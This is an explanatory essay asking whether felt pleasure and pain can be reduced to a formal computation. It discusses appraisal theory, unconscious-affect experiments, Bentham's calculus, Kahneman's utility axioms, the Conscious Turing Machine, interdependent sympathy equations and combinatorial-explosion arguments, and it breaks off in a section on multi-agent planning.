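# Whether subconscious pleasure and pain can be reduced to a formal computation

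## What it would mean to compute pleasure and pain

People can tell how good or bad a situation feels to them, usually within moments and without deliberating. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have asked whether that judgement is a calculation, and whether anyone could write the calculation down. An ordinary dinner shows what the calculation would have to include.

You are choosing a restaurant for yourself and a friend. You pick a new one over the place you both know, where the food is predictable and good. Your dish is good, but your friend's is worse than anything the old place would have served, and you feel worse about it than you would if your friend had chosen. *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility* (Gädeke, Willems and colleagues, 2026) starts from a similar example. In its experiments with money lotteries, people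 reported lower happiness after a partner's bad result when they had made the choice themselves.

Several things seem to contribute to that one feeling: the taste of your own food, which was fine; what the two of you expected, since the same plate would have bothered you less in a motorway café; your friend's disappointment, some of which you catch; the fact that you made the choice and could have made another; and what your friend now thinks of you, or what you suppose they think. You see your friend's face and enjoy the evening a little less, without going through these one by one.

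On one view, which we can call the list account, the mind subconsciously calculates felt value from lists of pleasures, pains and social facts, such as who chose and who is watching. It assesses the entries together and uses the results as inputs to further assessments, a process called recursive combination. For example, your evening is worse because your friend is having a bad one. Your friend notices that you look miserable and enjoys the evening even less, which adds another entry to your list. The calculation therefore involves more than adding up the entries. If the account is right, someone could in principle write down the procedure and run it on a computer.

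The list account has two main rivals. Some critics accept that there is a calculation but think it is far too large for any brain or computer to carry out, because each further fact, option or layer of beliefs about other people's beliefs multiplies the cases. Other critics think the judgement rests on knowledge that nobody can state. A person may sense quite reliably that the mood at a dinner has turned unpleasant but be unable to give a rule for telling, so a programmer would have no rule to implement.

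The list account does not come from any single author or text. An early precursor is Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century scheme for summing pleasures and pains. The closest modern theory is appraisal theory, a group of psychological theories that say an emotion begins with a rapid evaluation of how an event bears on the person's goals. Psychologists posited this evaluation because people can respond differently to the same event. For example, one person who finds a mouse in the kitchen feels afraid, while another feels angry. *Emotions Represent Evaluative Properties Unconsciously* (Bonard, 2024) lists what appraisal theorists widely agree a person must evaluate: how relevant the event is to them or their group, what it implies for their well-being and goals, whether they expected it, how certain it is, who caused it, and how well they can cope. The full evaluation has to happen within about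 250 milliseconds, and its earliest parts within 50.

That list of questions is close to an inventory of the bad dinner. But Bonard argues that emotions represent values without our noticing, which doesn't show that a formula turns the answers into a feeling. The list doesn't determine how much your responsibility should count against your own good meal.

### Two meanings of "subconscious"

The computation would have to output a valence, meaning how good or bad a state is for the one in it, from very unpleasant to very pleasant. Researchers differ on whether valence has to be felt. *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning* (Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the subjective pleasantness or unpleasantness of emotion, which makes it a feeling by definition. *How do Faces Influence Behavior?* (Zhang and Winkielman, 2026) treats affect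 as a loose pattern of bodily changes, urges to act, evaluations and feelings, organised around valence, and counts none of these components as necessary. Under this usage, a state could be bad for you without your noticing.

The word "subconscious" is used for two different situations. In one, you have a feeling and can report it, but you aren't aware of the process behind it. *Unconscious Emotion* (Winkielman and Berridge, 2004) describes a study in which researchers flashed random visual patterns at people too briefly for them to notice. People who had received the same few patterns repeatedly later reported a better mood than people who had received patterns without repetition. They felt the mood but had no access to its cause. Bonard gives the example of someone who has just solved a hard mathematical problem and consciously thinks how wonderful that is. According to appraisal theory,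 their mind has first settled whether the event was relevant, expected and of their own making, but they have no impression of having done this.

In the other situation, people don't report the reaction itself. Winkielman and Berridge tried to create this situation using a soft drink. Participants classified a clearly visible neutral face as male or female, unaware that happy, neutral or angry faces had also flashed up. Some rated their feelings before tasting a new lemon-lime drink, and the rest rated them afterwards. The hidden faces did not affect the ratings, either on a simple mood scale or on a longer one covering particular emotions. But thirsty participants poured and drank more after happy faces than after angry ones, and in a second experiment they were willing to pay about twice as much for the drink.

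The experimenters conclude that the faces caused a reaction that was strong enough to change behaviour but that participants were not aware of. Forgetting cannot explain this lack of awareness, because some participants rated their feelings immediately after the faces appeared. But the argument relies on a null result, and a faint feeling that neither scale was fine enough to detect would produce the same pattern. In *The Challenge of “Defining” Emotions*, Ortony (2025) argues that the drink experiments cannot show an unconscious emotion, because an emotion is a feeling and an unfelt feeling is a contradiction. On this view, the experiments may instead show "undifferentiated affect", a general positive or negative state that is often inaccessible to consciousness. This disagreement seems to be more about the word "emotion" than about what happened to the thirsty participants.

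Subconscious affect means a positive or negative reaction that changes behaviour or the body although the person does not report feeling it, or cannot say how it arose. The evidence is stronger for some forms than for others. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* distinguishes the unconscious perception of emotional stimuli from affective states that are themselves unconscious, and treats the first as comparatively straightforward to study. For instance, some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex respond to emotional expressions on faces that they report not seeing.

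The list account doesn't require unfelt feelings. At the restaurant, you would readily admit to feeling bad, but what led to the feeling would be unclear to you. Bonard points out that one can think the evaluation is unconscious while denying that emotions ever are, as some psychologists do.

A tacit judgement is one that a person makes reliably without being able to state the rule behind it. You may be aware of a feeling, and even know that your friend's face set it off, but be unable to state the rule that connects the face to the feeling. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* cites considerable experimental evidence that people have poor introspective access to some features of their own emotion and motivation. That evidence fits the idea of tacit judgement but does not establish that no rule exists. Most English speakers reliably put "big" before "red" without being able to say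 why, yet grammarians have written down rules for the order of adjectives.

### Computable and tractable

A value is computable if a finite step-by-step procedure can obtain it, however long that takes. It is tractable if a procedure can obtain it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. The list account can be true only if the values of pleasure and pain are computable. If brains calculate these values in real time, the values must also be tractable or close to it.

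Suppose *n* yes-or-no facts describe the evening: your dish was good, your friend's was not, you chose, and so on. Comparing every pair of facts takes roughly *n*² steps. But if any combination of facts might feel different from the rest, a procedure has to examine each combination separately, which takes 2ⁿ steps.

| Number of facts (*n*) | *n*² steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 |
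| 50 | 2,500 | about 1,126,000,000,000,000 |

Both tasks are computable, but at a billion steps a second, a machine would finish the 2,500 steps in a few millionths of a second and would need thirteen days for the number of steps shown to the right.

Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that gaps of this size amount to differences in kind, like the gap between reading one 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. Computer scientists therefore call a procedure efficient when a fixed power of *n* bounds its running time, and inefficient when the time grows exponentially. Aaronson admits that this convention has silly cases, such as a procedure needing *n* to the power 10,000 steps, which counts as efficient but would be useless. Such cases turn up rarely enough in practice that computer scientists keep the convention. A more relevant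 caveat for felt value is that with only ten facts, as in the top row of the table, even the exponential method takes few steps.

Showing that one method of calculation is too slow does not show that every method is. Aaronson retells a point the logician Kurt Gödel made about this in a 1956 letter. A computer can find out whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols by trying all 2ⁿ strings of that length, but with *n* at 1,000 the stars would burn out before it finished. Gödel saw that it would still be hard to rule out a much faster method. Similarly, counting the possible dinners and getting an enormous number shows that evaluating them one by one is hopeless, but it does not yet show that the mind lacks a better method.

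### Three things "reduce to a computation" can mean

The most modest claim is that a formula can use the facts of a dinner with a friend to predict the number you would mark on a mood scale, or whether you will offer to pay for your friend's meal. The formula need not resemble anything in your head. A large enough record of past dinners might be enough to make these predictions.

A stronger claim is that the computation reproduces the process. It would go through the same intermediate results as the person, in a comparable time, and make the same mistakes. This is harder to establish, because different processes can lead to the same prediction. Parr and colleagues describe this difficulty for three theories of what makes an outcome feel good: that it is rewarding in itself, better than expected, or better than what another choice would have brought. All three imply that a larger reward feels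 better. Your friend's bad dish fits them equally well, since it was bad, worse than you had both hoped, and worse than what the old place would have served. A formula based on any one of these theories could predict your mood correctly every time, so to tell them apart an experimenter has to find cases where their predictions differ.

The most ambitious claim is about what the feeling *is*. Campero (2024), in *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience*, collects thirteen conditions that researchers have proposed as constituents of felt pleasure and pain. Many such proposals rest on computational functionalism, the thesis that a system has experiences because of its computational organisation. Campero thinks the thesis is plausible enough to investigate but reports that nobody has settled what "computational" means in it. On some readings, a sufficiently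 complex object, such as a wall, implements any computation, which would make the thesis empty. Other people reject the project outright. The chapter *From Pain to Suffering* imagines an alien who asks a human why pain is so unwelcome. The human answers that pain hurts, and that hurting is just how pain feels. When the alien asks what a feeling is, quite a few human thinkers would reply that feelings are irreducible.

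They may be right, but the list account could still be true. A person can believe that no formula will capture what guilt is and still accept that a formula predicts who will feel guilty and how much. The list account and its rivals differ mainly on prediction and reproduction, and only slightly on the nature of feeling.

### Where the views part

Four questions divide them.

1. **Is there one quantity to compute?** The entry on pleasure in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tradition that takes pleasure to be a single simple feature of experience, present to a greater or lesser extent. In a similar spirit, *The Algorithmic Agent Perspective and Computational Neuropsychiatry* treats valence as a single number. Bain and Brady (2014), in *Pain, Pleasure, and Unpleasure*, warn that even the apparently obvious idea that pain and pleasure are opposites is open to doubt. If your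 enjoyment of the food and your guilt about your friend do not lie on one scale, a total may not exist.

2. **Do short formulas predict it?** A handful of terms might account for most of the rise and fall in how people say they feel, or they might leave most of it unexplained.

3. **How much do people really combine?** The exponential column is frightening only if people take in dozens of facts in every combination, or follow what you think your friend thinks you think through many levels. If they stop after a few, the calculation may be small.

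4. **Can examples replace rules?** A model trained on thousands of judged situations might match human judgement although nobody ever stated a rule to it. The critics who appeal to unstatable knowledge would then have to say whether knowledge that people cannot put into words is also knowledge that a computation cannot capture.

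## The view that feeling is a calculation over lists

A case for the list account can start from the procedure in Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) for working out what a pleasure or pain is worth. Bentham wrote it for lawmakers because he thought their job was to produce pleasures and prevent pains.

According to Bentham, the value of a single pleasure or pain to one person depends on four circumstances: intensity, duration, certainty and propinquity, meaning how soon it will come. An act that causes a pleasure has two further properties. Fecundity is the chance that more feelings of the same kind will follow, and purity is the chance that feelings of the opposite kind will not. A night of heavy drinking, for example, has low purity because pain is likely to follow the pleasure. The seventh circumstance is extent, the number of people the act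 affects.

The procedure goes person by person. You list each pleasure the act seems to produce at first, then each pain it produces at first, then the later pleasures and the later pains, which is where fecundity and purity come in. You add up the pleasures, add up the pains and take the balance. Then you repeat this for everyone else the act touches, total the good balances and the bad balances, and set one total against the other. For the choice of the new restaurant, with invented numbers, the account might run like this:

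| | You | Your friend |
|---|---|---|
| First pleasures | +6 (a good dish) | +2 (the company) |
| First pains | −1 (the noise) | −5 (a bad dish) |
| Later pleasures | +1 (telling the story) | 0 |
| Later pains | −3 (guilt on the way home) | −1 (hungry at midnight) |
| Balance | +3 | −4 |

The total is −1, so picking the new place was, on the whole, a slightly bad act.

The procedure is less complete than the table makes it look. Bentham doesn't explain how to arrive at the +6. He gives no unit, and no rule for whether a pleasure twice as intense and half as long is worth the same. The −3 for guilt is even harder to work out, because it depends on how bad your friend's evening was, which may depend in turn on how guilty you look. Bentham's steps finish each person's account before adding the accounts together, so they contain no recursive combination.

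Bentham does not expect this process to be "strictly pursued" before every moral judgement or every act of a legislature or court. He asks only that people keep it in view, because the closer they come to it, the more exact they will be. He also claims that people already reason this way when they see their own interest clearly. Land, for example, is worth more to a buyer who will have it sooner, for longer and with more certainty. But he admits that the buyer ignores the intensity, fecundity and purity of the pleasures, three of the six circumstances that apply to a single person, because they depend on what he later does with the land.

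That gap is a problem for a lawmaker who calculates on paper. It matters less if the mind calculates subconsciously, because then nobody has to carry out the process deliberately. But a defender of the list account needs evidence that the mind does this, and the price of land is weak evidence.

### Adding moments together

Bentham's circumstances include intensity and duration, and the obvious way to combine them is to multiply. In an 1881 passage quoted in *Back to Bentham* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997), the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a machine that would do this for a feeling that keeps changing. It would record the intensity of a person's pleasure at every instant and draw it as a curve. The quantity of happiness between two moments would be the area between the curve and the zero line. An hour at +3 followed by twenty minutes at −6 comes to 60 × 3 − 20 × 6, or 60.

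Kahneman and his co-authors think such measurement is difficult but not hopeless. They compare pleasure with felt temperature, which is equally private. People's reports of the pleasure of sugar solutions and the pain of electric shocks vary in an orderly way with the strength of the stimulus, and the pattern is similar across people. The temperature and pleasure scales also each have a recognisable neutral point, "neither hot nor cold" or "neither pleasant nor unpleasant", which serves as a zero.

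Kahneman and colleagues work out when one may add measurements of separate moments, which the measurements alone don't settle. They start from instant utility, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a moment as the person reports it or an instrument records it. A profile *f* gives the instant utility *f(t)* at each time *t* of an episode. Here *f* & *g* means profile *f* followed by profile *g*, *f* ≽ *g* means *f* has at least as much total utility as *g*, and *f* ∼ *g* means the two have equal total utility.

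| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Neutral time | *f* & 0 ∼ *f* | Adding a stretch that feels neither good nor bad changes nothing. |
| 2. Better moments | If *f(t)* ≥ *g(t)* at every *t*, then *f* ≽ *g* | Improving some moments never makes the whole worse. |
| 3. Better parts | If *f* ≽ *g*, then *f* & *h* ≽ *g* & *h* and *h* & *f* ≽ *h* & *g* | Whichever of two stretches is better stays better, whatever comes before or after it. |
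| 4. Equal additions | *f* ≽ *g* exactly when *f* + *c* ≽ *g* + *c*, with *c* added for equally long in each | Raising both profiles by the same amount for the same time leaves their order alone. |

The first three conditions, with some technical assumptions about continuity and ordering, hold if and only if there is a function *v* such that

*f* ≽ *g* exactly when ∫ *v*(*f(t)*) d*t* ≥ ∫ *v*(*g(t)*) d*t*.

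You convert each moment's rating with *v* and then add the results over time. The function *v* never decreases and gives 0 for a neutral moment, but it can stretch the scale. If *v* leaves good ratings unchanged and doubles bad ones, the evening above comes to 180 − 240 = −60, so it now counts as bad instead of good. The first three conditions therefore permit addition but don't determine which *v* to use.

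Together with conditions 1 and 2, condition 4 removes that freedom by requiring *v* to be a straight line. The raw ratings can then go into the sum unchanged, and the sum for the evening is again +60. So far, the sum only ranks episodes. To make it the total itself, Kahneman and colleagues add one more condition, that the total for two consecutive stretches equals the sum of their separate totals: *U*(*f* & *g*) = *U*(*f*) + *U*(*g*).

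Condition 3 is the crucial one, and it looks false. Whether you would rather spend the afternoon reading or on a strenuous walk depends on whether you spent the morning at a computer or playing tennis. Kahneman and colleagues raise this example themselves and reply that the condition applies to ratings of moments, not to activities. If tennis makes the walk less pleasant, the ratings during the walk will already be lower, so one can safely add them.

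The reply works, but it creates a problem for the list account because it makes every interaction between one thing and another part of the momentary rating. At the dinner, that rating must already reflect the food, what you expected of it, your friend's face and your part in the choice. The theorem takes the rating as given, so it doesn't explain how the mind arrives at it, which is what the list account is about.

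Kahneman and colleagues also offer the theory as a standard for judging how good an episode was, not as a description of what people do. Their own experiments found that people's memories of an episode largely ignore its length. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, criticizes the theory even as a standard and finds philosophical problems with condition 3 and with giving every moment the same weight regardless of when it comes.

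### Expected futures and competing weights

Two more recent proposals go inside the moment. Both come from people designing artificial minds, and both specify the arithmetic.

Garg (2019), in *RTOP*, describes an agent that stores its experiences as sequences of sights, sounds and actions, along with the pleasure or pain that came with them. Each sense supplies its own number, and a weighted sum combines them:

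P_net = c₁ P_hunger + c₂ P_touch + c₃ P_muscle pain + …

When the agent meets something familiar, it looks up what followed on earlier occasions and builds a tree of possible futures. Every branch carries a probability and a change in net pleasure. In Garg's example, the agent sees an image that leads 70 per cent of the time to nothing pleasant or unpleasant. The other 30 per cent of the time there is a change of +0.5. After that, with probability 0.7, a further +1.0 arrives and then, for certain, −0.5. The remaining branch adds nothing. To value the tree, the agent multiplies each change by the probability of getting that far:

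| Change in net pleasure | Chance of getting that far | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 30% | +0.15 |
| +1.0 | 21% | +0.21 |
| −0.5 | 21% | −0.105 |
| Value of the tree | | +0.255 |

Garg defines an agent's happiness as the total over all the futures it is currently predicting, which is joy when positive and sorrow when negative. The agent takes whichever action it expects to bring the most happiness.

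Bentham left vague how certainty should count, and this account makes it multiplication by a probability. It also explains how you can feel bad before anything bad has happened. When your friend frowns at the first mouthful, a bad evening becomes more likely. Psychologists have fitted a similar short equation, built from rewards and expectations, to people's reports of momentary happiness.

But Garg's design is untested as a model of human feeling. In one trial, the program could speak eight words. A user held up a picture of a wheel and raised the program's "comfort" level whenever it said "wheel". Within two or three minutes, it was repeating only "wheel". The trial shows that stored pleasure and pain can steer a program's choices, but nobody compared the program's happiness score with a person's. The pleasures and pains are also all physical, so your friend's disappointment could count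 only if it had tended to come before something like hunger or a sore muscle. Garg simply stipulates the constants c₁, c₂ and so on, which set how much hunger counts relative to muscle pain.

Blum and Blum (2021), in *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness*, use no fixed constants of that kind. They start from global workspace theory, in which the neuroscientist Bernard Baars compares the mind to a theatre. Many unconscious specialists sit in the dark, and conscious content is whatever is on the small lit stage. They turn the theatre into a mathematical object, the Conscious Turing Machine, which replaces the audience with a very large number of processors and the stage with a memory that holds one item at a time.

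At every clock tick, each processor submits a packet of information with a numerical weight. The sign of the weight marks the information as good or bad. Its size, which Blum and Blum call the intensity, is the processor's estimate of how important it is for the packet to reach the stage. The packets then compete in pairs in a knockout competition. The winner of each match moves up, carrying the sum of both packets' intensities and the sum of their signed weights. Blum and Blum call the second sum the mood.

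Suppose four processors put forward these packets at the dinner:

| Packet | Weight | Intensity | Share of time on stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| My dish tastes good | +3 | 3 | 30% |
| My friend looks miserable | −4 | 4 | 40% |
| I chose this place | −2 | 2 | 20% |
| The conversation is pleasant | +1 | 1 | 10% |

The mood is 3 − 4 − 2 + 1 = −2, or −0.5 on average. In the version of the machine that Blum and Blum prefer, chance decides each match, with odds proportional to intensity. Your friend's face beats the taste of your dish with probability 4/7. It then carries the pair's combined intensity of 7 into the final against the other pair's 3 and wins with probability 7/10, so its overall chance is 4/7 × 7/10 = 4/10. Blum and Blum prove that under this rule a packet's chance of reaching the stage always equals its share of the total intensity, whichever packets it meets along the way. So you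 are conscious of different things for most of the evening, and the mood that comes with each is the sum of all four.

In this model, pain is a packet with a large negative weight. Severe pain is so intense that hardly any other packet can win, and every processor devotes a proportional share of its effort to reducing it. Above a fixed threshold, the broadcast interrupts all processors, which stop their current work. Blum and Blum use this to explain the moment when a ligament tears. Milder, chronic pain makes it harder for other thoughts to get through. Extreme pleasure also keeps other thoughts off the stage, but Blum and Blum do not treat it as pain with the sign reversed. Processors are designed to raise weights, so a change from −2 to −1 counts as pleasure, just as a change from +2 to +3 does. This is also why people in pain seek pleasure to offset it, while people enjoying themselves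 rarely seek pain.

The design helps the list account in two ways. First, adding up takes little time. With ten million processors, about the number of columns in the human cortex, the competition needs at most 69 ticks, because its height grows only with the logarithm of the number of processors. Second, a designer doesn't have to set the weights, because the processors adjust their own. A processor that was right when the winning packet was wrong raises its future weights, for instance by half, and one that was wrong corrects itself.

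The evidence for this view is much weaker than the mathematics. Blum and Blum support their account of pain with a novelist's description of a wounded soldier, a writer's memory of pain so severe that she lost language, and a study in which people with chronic pain did worse on learning tests. All three fit the idea that pain crowds out other thoughts, but they aren't evidence about whether a person's mood on an ordinary evening is the sum of good and bad weights. Blum and Blum chose addition partly because it is quick to compute.

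### When two people's feelings depend on each other

Neither design gives a rule for two people who each feel partly what the other feels. A small example shows that this case need not be a vicious circle, though it sounds more like one than any other part of the list account.

Let *a* be how good the evening would be for the first friend if she took no notice of the second, and let *b* be the same for the second. Say *a* = 4 and *b* = −2. Each friend then adds half of the other's total feeling:

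V_A = *a* + 0.5 V_B

V_B = *b* + 0.5 V_A

Each total appears in the definition of the other, but two equations with two unknowns can be solved here. Substituting the second into the first gives V_A = 4 + 0.5 × (−2 + 0.5 V_A) = 3 + 0.25 V_A, so V_A = 4 and V_B = 0. The second friend's bad food exactly cancels the effect of half of the first friend's total, so the second friend's mood adds nothing to the first friend's.

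People at a restaurant do not solve simultaneous equations, but they can arrive at the same place by reacting to each other repeatedly. Start both friends at their private values and let each one update on the other's last state:

| Round | V_A | V_B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | −2 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | −0.125 |

Every round halves the remaining error. If we write *s* for the sympathy weight, the number that was 0.5 above, the first friend's feeling is the sum *a* + *sb* + *s*²*a* + *s*³*b* + … The terms are her own evening, her friend's evening, her friend's pleasure in her evening, and so on. As long as *s* lies between 0 and 1, the terms shrink towards nothing and the sum settles at

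V_A = (*a* + *sb*) / (1 − *s*²).

With *s* = 0.5, a mind that stopped after three or four rounds would lose very little accuracy. With *s* = 0.9, it would take 22 rounds to cut the error to a tenth, and the two friends would end up at about 11.6 and 8.4, which is extreme pleasure for one decent dish and one bad one.

At *s* = 1 the equations have no solution. They become V_A = 4 + V_B and V_B = −2 + V_A, which together require 0 to equal 2. If the friends react to each other in rounds, their combined feeling climbs by 2 every round without end. Above 1, the equations have a solution again, but it makes no sense. With *s* = 2, the solution is V_A = 0 and V_B = −2. No sequence of reactions from the starting values leads there, and improving the first friend's meal from 4 to 5 would lower her total to −1/3.

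Adding a third friend makes the condition stricter. If all three give weight 0.5 to each of the others, each person's weights add up to 1, and the loop fails just as it did for two friends at *s* = 1. In a group of eleven with equal weights, the loop can settle only if each person gives every other person a weight below 0.1. More generally, the loop will always settle if each person's weights on the others add up to less than 1, counting negative weights for envy or spite as positive. Either people feel less sympathy for each person in a larger group, or simple addition is the wrong rule for groups.

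The calculation is tractable in the strict sense. For *n* people there are *n* equations, and the schoolbook method of eliminating one unknown at a time solves them in about *n*³ steps, which is around a thousand for ten people and a million for a hundred.

In economics, Bergstrom (1999) studies a more general form of such systems in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*. Each person's utility depends on their own consumption and on other people's utilities, and Bergstrom asks when everyone's consumption determines a unique utility for each person. He shows that the well-behaved cases fall under the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices. Roughly, these are tables of coefficients in which each person's effect on their own utility outweighs everyone else's combined effect on it, which is the rule that the weights add up to less than 1.

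Bergstrom also works out which different systems of interdependent utilities lead to the same preferences over who gets what. In the formula for V_A above, the denominator, 1 − *s*², is the same for every possible evening, so the first friend ranks evenings exactly as she would if she added *a* + *sb* once and stopped. We could tell only from the size of her feelings, not from her choices, whether she takes her friend's reaction to her own reaction into account or just gives her friend's dinner half the weight of her own.

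The equations also assume that each friend knows what the other really feels. In life, V_B would be her guess at her friend's feeling, perhaps including her guess at his guess about hers. Within these limits, the example is still useful because it shows that calculating two pleasures that depend on each other can be an ordinary, quickly solvable problem.

### The argument from the physical brain

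Some people think all this detail is unnecessary. They argue that the brain is a finite physical system, and that a computer can in principle work out whatever such a system does. Since the brain produces the judgement of how good or bad a situation feels, they conclude that this judgement must be computable, whether or not anyone ever finds the formula.

The second premise carries most of the weight. It is a version of the physical Church–Turing thesis, the hypothesis that no physical process can do anything that a step-by-step procedure could not reproduce. It is a conjecture about physics and not a theorem, and finiteness doesn't guarantee it, because a finite lump of matter can still have quantities that vary continuously. Nobody has produced a convincing physical counterexample, however, and a defender can soften the premise without losing much. It would be enough for a procedure to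 approximate the brain closely, and if the brain is partly random, for the procedure to give the right odds for each judgement. (The Conscious Turing Machine already tosses coins.)

If the claim is only about what people report, we can derive it without physics. Suppose a person can tell apart only finitely many situations and answers on a scale from 0 to 100. Then we can compute the reports from a table with one row for each situation, listing the odds of each answer. Looking up a row is a valid step-by-step procedure. If fifty yes-or-no facts defined each situation, the table would have too many rows for anyone to fill in, but it would still exist mathematically.

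That argument is sound, but "computable" here means at most that some procedure exists. The argument doesn't provide the procedure, which could be long.

The brain is better evidence about speed, since it judges within moments. This weakens the objection that felt value is too complex to compute at all, but it doesn't show which shortcuts the brain takes or how badly they would fail on a larger problem.

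The argument from the brain gives the least support to the list account's distinctive claim, that the procedure works on items one could name. A simulation of your brain at the restaurant would take in voltages and chemical concentrations. It might give the right rating even if no line of the program corresponded to "my friend is disappointed" or "I chose this place". Similarly, a weather forecasting program calculates how pressures, temperatures and wind speeds change across a grid, and it can predict a muggy afternoon without taking "muggy" as an input. Showing that the weather is computable would not show that it can be computed from a list of the words people use for it.

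Blum and Blum believe firmly in computation, but they write that even a complete description of the brain and the technology to duplicate it would not explain what gives rise to feelings of pain and pleasure. They look for the answer in the architecture of the system. The packets in their machine also do not have to be nameable. The processors exchange them in an inner language called Brainish, which Blum and Blum suppose is far more expressive than English and can carry thoughts that have no words or symbols. So one could accept their whole account, including its signed weights and summed mood, and still deny that anybody could write the list down.

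A defender of the list account therefore has to add the claim that the named facts are enough. If two evenings agree on every entry (who chose, what each person expected, how the food was, who was watching), they should feel equally good to the same person. Researchers could test that if they fixed the list in advance. Otherwise, whenever two matching evenings felt different, the defender could defend the account by adding whatever distinguished them. Adding entries also has a drawback, because each new yes-or-no entry doubles the number of possible lists.

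## The view that the calculation is too large to carry out

Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible evenings. Thirty such facts distinguish more than a billion evenings, and thirty may be too few. Critics who think the calculation is too large rely mainly on this kind of growth, which computer scientists call a combinatorial explosion.

Stenseke (2024), in *On the computational complexity of ethics*, illustrates the problem with a salad bar. The paper is about moral decisions, but the example is about pleasure, so it applies to felt value with little adjustment. You can immediately rate how good each ingredient tastes on its own, from −10 to +10. A quick way to make a salad is to take every ingredient that scores above zero, which requires checking each one only once. But this method combines sun-dried tomatoes with pineapple, which each score above 9 alone and −10 together.

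The taste of a salad is not the sum of the tastes of its ingredients, so you can't find the best salad by picking the best ingredients. You have to consider combinations. Three ingredients allow seven salads, and *n* ingredients allow 2ⁿ − 1, so a bar with 30 ingredients offers over a billion. If you could imagine the taste of one salad per second, it would take you about 34 years to consider them all.

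Adding 30 ingredients multiplies the number of possible salads by about a billion, which cancels out a billionfold gain in speed. Someone who could imagine a billion salads a second would finish the 30-ingredient bar in about a second, but would need about 37 years for 60 ingredients. (Stenseke gives 37 billion years for this case, which is the right figure for one salad a second.)

The number of possibilities grows even larger when order matters, as it does with actions. Ordering a dessert to share and then apologising to your friend is different from apologising first. Stenseke counts 15 ways to choose one or more of four possible actions if order is irrelevant, and 64 if it isn't. For ten actions, the same method gives 1,023 choices without order and 9,864,100 with it.

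All this depends on the assumption that taste has no structure, so you can learn the value of a salad only by tasting it, and you learn nothing about one salad by tasting another. Then an exhaustive search is unavoidable, because any salad you skip might be the best. But real tastes do have structure. Once you know that pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes clash, you can probably ignore the 268,435,456 salads that contain both. Stenseke accepts that an experienced cook would start from a few ingredients that go well together, try some additions, and quickly get an almost perfect salad, though with no guarantee that it is the best.

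### Rating, searching and specifying

The argument from combinatorial explosion often conflates three tasks. Rating means working out how good one situation is. Searching means finding the best of all possible situations. Specifying means writing down or learning the value function, the rule that gives each situation its value.

In Stenseke's salad example, searching through the possible salads and specifying the taste function both lead to a combinatorial explosion. Recording the function would require writing down a billion unrelated scores. Rating a single salad does not lead to such an explosion, since Stenseke simply assumes that you can do it in a second.

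When you feel bad at dinner, your mind is rating only the evening you are in. It may compare that evening with a few alternatives, such as the old restaurant, but it doesn't have to know how you would have felt under every other combination of facts. So the salad count is no reason to think that the feeling itself is too large to compute.

The size of the calculation is a problem for the claim that someone could write the procedure down. The brain has a similar problem, because it must store the value function somehow. How serious the problem is depends on how many of the facts interact. Suppose there are 30 yes-or-no facts, each with its own effect. Some pairs, like the pineapple and the tomatoes, may also have a joint effect, as may some groups of three.

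| What can affect the value | Numbers to specify for 30 facts |
|---|---|
| Single facts | 30 |
| Single facts and pairs | 465 |
| Single facts, pairs and triples | 4,525 |
| Every combination | 1,073,741,824 |

Thirty facts form 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. If only single facts and pairs matter, you can rate any evening by adding up at most 465 numbers, and a patient researcher could estimate them all. The last row restricts taste no more than the salad bar example did. The calculation becomes too large only when many facts interact at once, so that a particular set of nine facts, for example, feels different from anything you could predict from its smaller parts.

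Finding the best combination can be hard even when the function that rates combinations is easy to specify. If the pair effects can take any values, every known method that is guaranteed to find the best of the billion combinations takes exponential time in the worst case. So a mind could rate any evening it experiences and still be unable to work out what its perfect evening would be, as seems to be true of most people.

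In *Evaluative Cognition*, the philosopher John Pollock argues that minds have to exploit structure of this kind. Suppose an agent stored its values only as a ranking of situations from best to worst. If 150 simple features mattered to it, which Pollock thinks is a low number for a human, he estimates that the ranking would need at least 2³⁰⁰ entries, more than the number of elementary particles in the universe.

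An agent that stored numbers could do much better, because numbers can be added. It would store a value for each simple feature, assume that the value of a combination is the sum, and record the exceptions. Pollock's example of an exception is eating a dill pickle and then vanilla ice cream. The combination is worth less than the sum of the two separate values, so it gets its own entry. With this scheme, the agent needs about 300 entries. A ranking can't be shortened in the same way, because knowing that ice cream is your third favourite thing and coffee your fifth doesn't tell you where to rank ice cream with coffee.

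Pollock's argument is about storage, and he offers no experiment showing that people store values this way. The argument also works only if exceptions are rare. They may be rare for desserts but common for company, where the same joke can please or hurt depending on who is present. Psychologists can measure how many factors people combine.

### Other people's minds

Rating becomes harder when other people's thoughts are part of what matters. You care whether your friend blames you, and perhaps whether your friend thinks that you blame yourself. With only two people, there is one chain of thoughts about thoughts at each depth, since after "my friend thinks that" the next person has to be you. With more people, the chains branch, and following everyone's thoughts about everyone else to depth *d* gives (*n* − 1)ᵈ chains, where *n* is the number of people. For five people at depth 4, there are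 4⁴ = 256 chains, such as what Anna thinks that Ben thinks that you think that Carla thinks.

The number of chains grows rapidly with depth. At depth 2, five people produce 16 chains and eleven produce 100, which is manageable. At depth 4, eleven people produce 10,000.

The earlier equations for two friends whose feelings depended on each other avoided this problem because each friend knew what the other really felt. When everyone is right about everyone else, all the chains that end with Carla's feelings lead to the same number, so one equation per person is enough. The chains have to be kept separate only when people may be mistaken. For example, your friend may not blame you at all but may worry that you think they do.

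*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) expresses this mathematically. It builds on the partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions under uncertainty. In this model, the world is always in one of several states. The agent chooses actions, which change the state with certain probabilities and bring rewards. The agent cannot see the state directly, so it uses clues, such as a frown, to update the probability it assigns to each state.

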